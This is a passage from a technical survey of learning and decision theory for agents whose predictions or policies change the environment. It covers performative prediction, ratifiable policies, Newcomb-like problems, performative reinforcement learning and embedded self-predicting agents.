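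Training may also fail to converge, as retraining can when people react strongly to the predictions. A model that gave honest forecasts in training might optimize for something else on new questions.

The protection also depends on the training method. Treutlein and Hudson note that a model trained on historical data gains nothing from steering, because it can't change the past, so it may never learn to. But some forms of reinforcement learning try out different forecasts and favour those that score well, and these scores include the effect of the forecast on the world. In the newspaper's case, such training would favour announcing that a run is certain, because that forecast would score best. Developers can also bring the incentive back unintentionally if they try many training set-ups, each with the outcome held fixed, and keep the one whose forecasts earn the highest total score. This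 search will favour a set-up that produces steering.

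## Policies in an environment that reacts to the policy

The newspaper's AI can influence a bank run only by announcing a number. A self-driving car or a recommendation system acts on the world directly, usually many times in a row. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by letting it act and collect rewards.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a, and these two alone determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The goal is a high total reward, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ below 1.

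Cautious self-driving cars don't fit this model, because other drivers learn how often they give way. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars. They define a Newcomblike decision process as one where rewards and transitions can depend on the policy as well as the action:

reward = R(s, a, s′, π), with the next state s′ drawn from T(s, a, π)

Recommendation systems also react to a user's policy. Someone may skip a cat video they would enjoy because they know watching it will fill their feed with cats. Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to what the car does rather than to what it was likely to do.

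### Policies that survive their own consequences

Many reinforcement learners are value-based. They estimate how much future reward each action will bring, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explore the others. Write q_π(a | s) for the true value of taking action a in state s when the agent otherwise follows π. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best one by this measure:

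π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) ≥ q_π(b | s) for every action b

The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophical decision theory, where it describes a choice that still looks best to someone who knows they have made it.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the final policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate for that policy and that it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. If the final policy kept taking an inferior action, a better action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move away from that policy. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

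In these continuous cases a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where several responses may be equally good. If the environment's response jumps, there may be no ratifiable policy, just as the school with a cutoff had no stable forecast.

A learner that stops exploring meets only the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, however bad the policy is.

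### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box with a small prize and an opaque box that may hold a large one. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and left it empty otherwise.

In the version from Bell and colleagues, the small prize is 5 and the large prize is 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee the outcome of its random choices, so if the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5. The policy's average reward is

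p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5. The optimal policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. A learner that starts at even odds observes that two-boxing earns more, so it two-boxes more often. The opaque box is then full less often, and the average reward falls from 7.5 towards 5. The learner's final estimates are correct, because one-boxing is worth close to nothing to an agent that almost always two-boxes.

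Giving way in traffic has the same structure. It may be the better choice in any single encounter, but a reputation for giving way makes every encounter worse.

A ratifiable policy can do far worse than this. In another example from Bell and colleagues, an agent that takes the first of two actions with probability p has its reward reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², whichever action it takes, and gets 1 more if it takes the first action. The optimal policy takes the first action 50.5 percent of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5. For any fixed p, though, the first action gives 1 more than the second, so the only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets a reward of −24.

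Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed while comparing actions, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the same reasoning can lead an agent to accept bets that lose it money. A causal reasoner might avoid these results by considering that it could be the predictor's simulation of the agent. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, it should take one box, which gains 10 if it is the simulation and loses only 5 if it is the real agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives ways of assigning such beliefs that make the optimal policy ratifiable, and a counterexample in which the most direct way fails.

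### Death in Damascus

Sometimes the only ratifiable policy is a random one. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects the man to be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The man may flip a coin to decide, and Death knows his policy but not how the coin lands. If the man stays with probability p, Death waits in Damascus with probability p, so staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing 10p. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so this is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, with an average reward of 5.

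Whether a learner can find this policy depends on how it chooses actions. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge here. If it explores 1 percent of the time, its average reward is only about 0.2, because Death can see which city it currently favours. Over many rounds, it may still divide its time fairly evenly between the two cities, so an observer who saw only the totals might think it had found the right policy.

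A softmax learner does better because its action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version where dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is again optimal, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy in simulations, as long as it became greedy slowly enough.

But even slow softmax learners can fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third. Near that policy, the more often the agent takes an action, the more reward the action gives, so a learner that slightly favours one action is rewarded for favouring it more and moves away from the policy. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They suspect that the same happens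 in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win. In simulations of this game, an ε-greedy learner's choices swung between the three moves in cycles that kept getting longer.

### Where ratifiable means stable

A policy is performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment that the stable policy produces. In a problem with only one state, such as Newcomb's problem or Death in Damascus, the stable policies are the same as the ratifiable ones.

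With several states, a policy can be ratifiable in every state it visits without being stable, because q_π measures the value of an action when the agent returns to π afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot could take a shortcut through a tunnel, but its policy would make it turn back just inside. Given that it would turn back, avoiding the tunnel is best, so the policy is ratifiable in every state the robot visits. It isn't stable, since a policy of entering the tunnel and driving on would be faster. If a policy is ratifiable in every state, including those it never visits, then it is stable. This follows from the standard result that, in a fixed environment, if no change to a single action helps in any state, no combination of changes helps either.

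If an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, its policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. Suppose two copies each earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one third of the time are all ratifiable. These policies earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average, so a learner can end up at a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. The Newcomblike model is broader than game theory because it doesn't require the other parties to respond rationally. This matters for traffic, since few drivers reason well about rare crashes.

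### Retraining a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to policies. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on π, and retraining finds the best policy for that environment. In Newcomb's problem, one round of retraining leads to two-boxing, whatever the starting policy.

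Mandal and colleagues set the Newcomblike framework aside because, they say, its random responses lead to no notion of equilibrium. This seems premature. Averaging over the randomness gives each policy definite expected rewards and transition probabilities, so a ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in much the same sense as theirs.

To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted visits d(s, a), which count how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The total reward is then a simple sum, and each round of retraining chooses d to maximise

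Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

where r is the current reward function. The second term is a penalty that favours spreading visits evenly, and it keeps the solution from jumping when the rewards change slightly. The visits must also be possible: the number of visits to a state must equal the number of starts there plus γ times the number of arrivals from other states.

That last requirement makes the problem harder than supervised learning. A lender can choose from the same set of models however applicants react, but when transition probabilities change, so does the set of possible visit patterns, and the pattern the agent chose last time may no longer be achievable. The convergence proof for supervised learning therefore doesn't apply directly. Mandal and colleagues instead work with the dual problem, which assigns a weight to each state's visits and whose set of allowed solutions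 stays fixed. The agent also learns about the new environment only from the states its current policy visits, whereas a lender can test any model on the same applicants' records.

They prove that retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. This can require an enormous penalty. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.001, λ must exceed about 190,000. If each reward is at most 1, the agent can earn at most 10 in total, so rewards would have almost no influence on the policy. Mandal and colleagues also show that, with a suitable λ, the result approaches both stability and optimality for the original objective as the sensitivities approach zero.

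Much smaller penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues simulated an agent guiding a character across a grid while other agents could give up some reward to override its moves. The other agents plan with slightly different maps and respond more or less sharply to the first agent's policy. With λ = 1, retraining settled unless their responses were too sharp. When the response was fixed at a milder level, retraining settled only if λ was large enough. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to problems with very many states, if a limited number of known features describe the rewards and transitions.

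### Mixtures of policies and the survival chain

In supervised learning with a convex loss, a learner can always reach a nearly stable mixture of models, however abruptly people react. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether the same is true of policies. A mixture μ is globally stable if its stability gap, now measured against fixed rival policies π′, is zero. This global gap is

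maximum over π′ of the average, over π in μ, of [V(π′ in M(π)) − V(π in M(π))]

where V is the expected total reward.

The local gap is a more limited comparison. It measures, at each state the deployed policies visit, how much the agent would gain by choosing differently there and then returning to the deployed policy. It weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means the policy is ratifiable in every state it visits.

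Mandal proves that a simple method can make the local gap as small as desired in any environment, even one that responds discontinuously. After each deployment, the agent updates its probabilities at every state by

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp(η × visits to s × value of a in s)

where η sets the step size. It finally draws at random from all the policies it has deployed. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the local gap after T deployments is at most √(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)². With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound doesn't fall to 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward, until about 69,000 deployments.

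Mandal shows that global stability can be impossible, using an example called the survival chain that he found with the help of the AI model Fable 5. In its simplest form, an agent passes through two stages and picks action 1 or 2 at each. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is always fatal. In world B, the actions are reversed. An agent that survives both stages receives a reward of 1 at every later step. Once the agent deploys a policy, the environment becomes whichever world that policy is less likely to survive.

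If the policy picks action 1 with probability y₁ at the first stage and y₂ at the second, it survives with probability y₁y₂ in world A and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in world B. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. No policy survives more than a quarter of the time in both worlds, and therefore no mixture does either.

Suppose there are two fixed rivals, one that always picks action 1 and one that always picks action 2. In each world, one of them certainly survives and the other certainly dies. At least one of them would therefore survive at least half the time in the worlds that any given mixture produces. Every mixture's survival rate is thus at least 25 percentage points below that of one of these rivals. With γ = 0.9, surviving is worth 8.1, so the global gap is always at least about 2.

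The local gap can still be almost zero if the agent chooses equally often between a policy that picks action 1 slightly more than half the time and one that picks it slightly less than half the time. Worlds A and B then occur equally often, and the agent survives almost a quarter of the time.

| Fixed rival | Survival in world A | Survival in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at both stages | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
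| Action 1 first, then even odds | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Action 1 at both stages | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Changing both stages in the same direction doubles the chance of survival, but the local test changes only one stage at a time, which gains almost nothing.

Supervised learning with a convex loss avoids this problem because averaging the parameters of two models gives a model that does at least as well as the two do on average. Mixing the actions of two policies can do worse than their average. The two fixed rivals survive half the time on average, but an agent that chooses between their actions at even odds at each stage survives only a quarter of the time, because it often switches plans halfway through. With a single stage, the agent can't switch plans, so the local and global gaps are the same.

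The example also depends on the environment detecting which policy the agent has drawn. An agent that secretly flipped a coin once to choose between the two fixed plans would survive half the time in either world.

Mandal recovers a form of global stability when the policy can change transition probabilities only slightly. If the transition probabilities for every state and action stay within a total distance ε_P of some fixed reference, a similar method reduces the global gap to about γε_P/(1 − γ)³, however the rewards react. With γ = 0.9 this gap is about 900ε_P, so keeping it below 1 requires ε_P to be below about 0.0011, or 0.11 percentage points.

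Mandal also proves a lower bound proportional to ε_P, but only for learners that have seen few trajectories compared with the number of actions. More data might reduce the gap below that bound but can't remove it entirely, because a milder version of the survival chain leaves every mixture with a gap proportional to ε_P².

### Reaching the optimal policy

An agent that judges whole policies instead of single actions can learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. It tries each policy long enough to see how the world responds, records the average reward, and keeps the best one. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well follows evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by the outcomes that tend to accompany it.

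*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores each candidate policy by its worst-case expected reward. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 1 and 10, and the predictor has accuracy α. Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the chance of winning the 10 by 2α − 1 but gives up the 1, so it raises expected reward when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that threshold. Because it knew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance, it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against, so its success here comes from scoring whole policies.

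Trying every policy is impractical in all but small problems, so recent methods improve a policy in small steps. Ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters, treating the environment as fixed. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 5 and 10, the slope with respect to the probability of one-boxing is −5, because one-boxing more often means giving up the small prize more often, so the method moves towards two-boxing. But one-boxing more often also makes the opaque box full more often, which adds 10 to the slope. The total slope is +5, which leads to one-boxing.

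Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full slope by deploying slightly altered policies and measuring how each performs in the environment it produces. They prove that this method gets close to a performatively optimal policy in a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations. For a fleet of cars, each evaluation would mean changing how the cars drive and waiting for other drivers to react.

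The proof also requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to be visited regularly, and a bonus for random behaviour that is strong enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. Under these conditions, any policy that small changes can't improve is optimal, but for an objective that includes the bonus. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 5 and 10, if the bonus were 5 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), the best policy would be to one-box only 73 percent of the time.

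*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds separate terms to the ordinary policy gradient for how the policy changes rewards and transitions. In the paper's simulations, the method earned substantially more reward than methods that aim for stability. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the description "converges to performatively optimal policies" suggests, because it leaves an error of order 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this error is, up to a constant factor, as large as the highest total reward any policy could earn.

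Even an optimal policy maximizes only the agent's own reward. If a car company rewarded its self-driving cars only for short journeys and few collisions, the optimal policy might be to drive just aggressively enough that everyone else stayed out of the way. The passengers would arrive on time, and other drivers could no longer exploit the cars' caution, but cyclists might stop using the road.

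## Agents that predict their own actions

A fleet of self-driving cars can learn from rewards how other drivers respond to it without any car predicting its own behaviour, but a car that plans ahead has to make such predictions. For example, whether it should join a crowded motorway depends on whether it will manage to change lanes before its exit. The part of its predictive model that forecasts its own actions is its self-model. When an agent uses a forecast of its own action to decide whether to take that action, the forecast can affect whether it comes true, much like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, except that the agent both makes the forecast and acts on it.

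### A map that changes the road

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two kinds of agent. Someone playing a video game sees a screen, presses buttons, and could in principle hold the whole game in mind. A robot acting in the world is part of what it tries to predict. Most theories of rational action describe agents like the player. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI.

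A fully detailed model of the world would be too big for a robot to store, because the part describing the robot would be as big as the robot itself. A short description of the world might still fit, since a program can contain its own source code. But the robot couldn't work out everything that follows from that description, including its own next thought.

Even with unlimited memory, an agent would face a second problem, because its prediction can change what it does. A robot that always did the opposite of what it predicted could never predict its own actions correctly.

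### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing too much about oneself can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, and it chooses like this:

1. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars".
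2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five and get 5 dollars. The part about the ten would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's logic can prove this. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and a long enough search finds it, so the agent takes the five.

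More thought won't help, because the agent has made no logical mistake. Its error is to judge the ten's worth from a statement that is true only because it won't take the ten. Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple world, where the shortest proof gives the correct values, but in a world that works the same way and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be the misleading one.

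Agents that reason with probabilities have a similar difficulty. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that the agent takes the ten is

probability of taking the ten and getting 10 dollars ÷ probability of taking the ten

If the agent is certain to take the five, this fraction is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes it well defined, but its value may still not be sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Going right would be a sign of damage, which would have many other bad consequences. So the agent keeps going left, regardless of what is on the right path.

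We could instead force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Over many rounds it would learn that the ten is worth 10 dollars. But it would learn only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. An applicant that learned from this to make a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. The trial of cautious self-driving cars was misleading for the same reason.

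### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Suppose two agents, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors, and each tries to predict the other by simulating it. A's simulation of B contains a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on, so neither agent ever finishes its prediction.

Computer scientists study questions that ordinary programs can't answer by imagining an oracle, a device that simply supplies the answers. Normally, an oracle for one class of machines can't answer questions about machines that use that oracle. These need a stronger oracle, whose users need a stronger one still. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that may call the same oracle. Each query names a machine M, an input and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than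 p. The oracle answers as follows:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The last rule prevents paradoxes. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. When a is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes. When a is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the machine outputs 1 half the time. The school that helped students above a cutoff had no stable forecast because its decision at the cutoff was not random. If it had helped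 a random half of the students whose forecast was exactly 1/2, that forecast would have been stable.

A table listing the probability of a yes for every possible query determines how the machines that use it behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. The table is a reflective oracle if all its answers are correct for those machines, which makes it a fixed point. The proof that such a table exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which also guarantees that ratifiable policies exist in continuous environments. The theorem applies because the oracle can answer yes with any probability at the threshold, so the set of correct answers has no gaps.

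### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer asked in 1993 when players who learn about each other end up predicting each other correctly. Their condition was that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. In its simplest form, this means that the player gives some positive probability to how the world, other players included, really behaves. More generally, there must be a constant C > 0 such that

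believed probability of h ≥ C × true probability of h, for every possible history h

A Bayesian agent's forecasts of what it will observe then converge to the true probabilities, even if the other players keep learning and changing. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is less than 10 bits of logarithmic loss.

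The condition is hard to meet when the agents model each other. Suppose each player has a list of strategies that the other might follow. The second player's best response may be missing from the first player's list. Adding it changes the first player's beliefs and may change its best response, which may then be missing from the second player's list. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A Nash equilibrium provides such a class if each player considers only the other's equilibrium strategy, but then the players have nothing to learn about each other's strategies.

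Reflective oracles give a much larger class. An agent's calculation of its best response can be a machine that calls the oracle, so the set of all such machines can include the agents that reason about it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea in 2016. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) states that the 2016 work did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The earlier work focused on agents that explore by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

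The class in the later paper contains every computable strategy and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. Players that don't know the rules still converge to one if they use Thompson sampling.

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI with a self-model, in 2023. It has separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. AIXI plans its whole future, but Self-AIXI only chooses the next action that would be best if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns that the agent keeps making these small improvements, it predicts better behaviour later on, so looking one step ahead becomes almost as good as looking further. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually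 acts like AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth. They didn't show that this assumption could be met, but Wyeth and colleagues constructed a self-predicting agent that meets it.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this division. Their agents have beliefs about universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts (observations and rewards), so it describes the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and predicts with the weighted average

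ρ(history) = Σ w(λ) λ(history)

The agent gets two kinds of forecast from ρ. Its self-model is ρ(a | history), the probability that it will take action a next. Its environment model is ρ(e | history, a), the probability that percept e will follow if it takes action a.

The agent updates its weights after its own actions as well as after its percepts:

w(λ | history, a) = w(λ | history) × λ(a | history) / ρ(a | history)

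For Self-AIXI, an action is evidence only about its own policy, but here it can also be evidence about other agents. Suppose two AI systems come from the same base model. When one considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it takes that action, and in many of these the other system acts the same way. Meulemans and colleagues call this resemblance functional similarity. They argue that it should get substantial prior weight, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that AIXI's kind of prior, which favours short programs, always links the agent's policy to its environment.

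The agent then chooses an embedded best response, a policy with the highest expected reward according to its environment model. This is well defined only if ρ gives every action positive probability after every history, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Without it, conditioning on an action with zero probability would give 0/0, as in the five-and-ten problem.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

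In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and wants only to maximise its own reward.

| Agent's reward | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent believes that the twin will match its action with probability p, whichever action it takes. It then expects 2p from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 3/4. If it is certain that the twin will match it, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

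Nobody has to tell the agents that they are copies. In a repeated version from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy was an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects for the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, each agent's probability that the other is a copy is

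α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

The probability that the agents are copies rises as mₖ falls, because copies require only one policy to have happened to defect every time, while separate agents require two. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice once this probability exceeds 1/2.

Suppose that 5 percent of policies defect forever against a defector, and that half of the rest drop out in each round, so mₖ = 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. If α is 10 percent, the agents' confidence changes as follows:

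| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 50.4% | Cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate. If α is 4 percent, the probability never rises above about 45 percent, and they defect forever. Pairs of agents with the same payoffs and way of reasoning can therefore earn either 2 or 1 per round in the long run, depending on what they believed before the first move.

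An impostor could exploit the more trusting pair's rule by defecting in each of the first five rounds, since the agent first cooperates in the fifth. The impostor would then earn 3 and the agent nothing. But the mismatch would prove that the impostor wasn't a copy, and the agent would defect from then on.

### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In one, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that can happen while the agents follow their policies. The agents may disagree about what would happen if they departed from those policies.

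The main convergence theorem concerns a game repeated forever, in which every player sees all the actions and knows its own rewards. It assumes that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and that each player always finds an exact embedded best response. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may be wrong by up to ε. A similar theorem covers players who see different things. Their actions can be correlated because their private histories act like private signals.

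An embedded equilibrium requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them took an action it never takes. They work this out from a shared distribution q, which describes how their policies are related. The policies might be related because a designer always installs the same program in both agents, for instance. The agents use q only for actions that are never taken, and use the true consequences for any action that is sometimes taken.

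Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if q makes the twins always match. If q instead keeps the other agent's policy fixed, embedded equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, and the twins defect. Whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium therefore depends on q, which the game itself does not specify. Agents that start with the same beliefs about everyone's actions converge to behaviour close to an approximate embedded equilibrium, but which equilibrium they approach still depends on those beliefs.

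### Good news or good effects

These agents follow evidential decision theory, so they choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that they take it. Causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, treats a choice as an outside intervention that changes only what the choice causes. A causal agent can still learn from what it observes, but it doesn't count the action it is considering as evidence about anything else.

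A causal decision theorist would object to cooperating with the twin, because the agent's choice has no effect on the twin's. If the twin cooperates with probability r, cooperating earns 2r and defecting earns 1 + 2r, so defecting earns 1 more whatever r is. Cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too, but on this view an agent should choose an action for its effects. The cosmic-ray example supports the objection. An evidential agent may avoid the right path because taking it would be a sign of damaged circuits, even though taking it can't damage them. A causal agent would take the state of its circuits as given and compare the two paths.

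Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that is separate from the system it models. An agent inside the world can't intervene from outside, because its deliberation is one of the processes it has to predict. If it ignores the evidence its own choice gives about similar agents, it predicts them less accurately and gets 1 instead of 2. They also point out that today's large sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions.

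Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if a twin that normally cooperates defected, which depends on why it defected. If the cause were a random fault, the other twin would still cooperate, and the faulty one would earn 3. If the cause were their shared reasoning, both would defect and earn 1. Neither case arises while both cooperate, so the agents can't learn from experience which one to plan for. Random exploration would expose them only to the first case. They would learn that defecting earns more, and value-based learners would move towards mutual defection, the only ratifiable policy here. Evidential reasoning therefore predicts the result of defecting correctly only when the defection is deliberate.

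We can't tell from behaviour alone how cooperating agents reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that has no self-model and considers it possible that its environment copies its actions. If it gives this hypothesis the same initial probability α, it comes to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agents. It is wrong about what causes the other player's actions, but it never observes anything that contradicts its hypothesis.

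### False beliefs that survive

A subjective equilibrium can be much worse than mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the general setting, where agents may have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. It is enough for each agent to believe that deviating from its policy would be disastrous, because it then never deviates and so never tests that belief.

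This can happen even if the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth some probability. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors every day, and the left door always gives a reward of 0.1. The agent gives a 5 percent probability to the truth, which is that the right door always gives 1, and 95 percent to the hypothesis that opening the right door ends all rewards forever. It therefore expects an average of 0.1 per day from the left door and 0.05 from the right, so it always goes left. Both hypotheses predict the same reward from the left door, so the agent never revises the 5 percent. It correctly forecasts everything it will see but earns a tenth of what it could, an outcome much like that of the agent that took the five-dollar bill.

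Self-prediction can make such beliefs harder to escape, because an embedded agent may also believe that it would open the right door only in a bad universe. Choosing that door would then be evidence of disaster, just as going right was evidence of a cosmic ray.

Kalai and Lehrer studied agents that treat their own policies as separate from everyone else's. They found that if such agents play a repeated game, see every action and know their own rewards, their behaviour in any subjective equilibrium matches that of some Nash equilibrium, even though they may be wrong about how others would react to an untried action. This result does not hold for embedded agents. Even in repeated games, some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does.

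Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can also fail because of similar beliefs. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that one of the assumptions behind Self-AIXI's convergence holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this with an AIXI-style prior and a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never settles on the best policy, even as judged by its own beliefs. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes avoid this particular failure.

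Exploration can correct false beliefs, but it can also be dangerous. With Thompson sampling, the agent with two doors would eventually act on its 5 percent hypothesis, open the right door and discover the larger reward. If the other hypothesis had been true, opening that door would have permanently ended the agent's rewards. Meulemans and colleagues regard safe exploration of this kind as an open problem.

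### From actions to weights

Some of these results don't need unlimited computation. The twins could work with a short list of hypotheses, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any beliefs with a grain of truth. The five-and-ten agent needs only a long but finite search.

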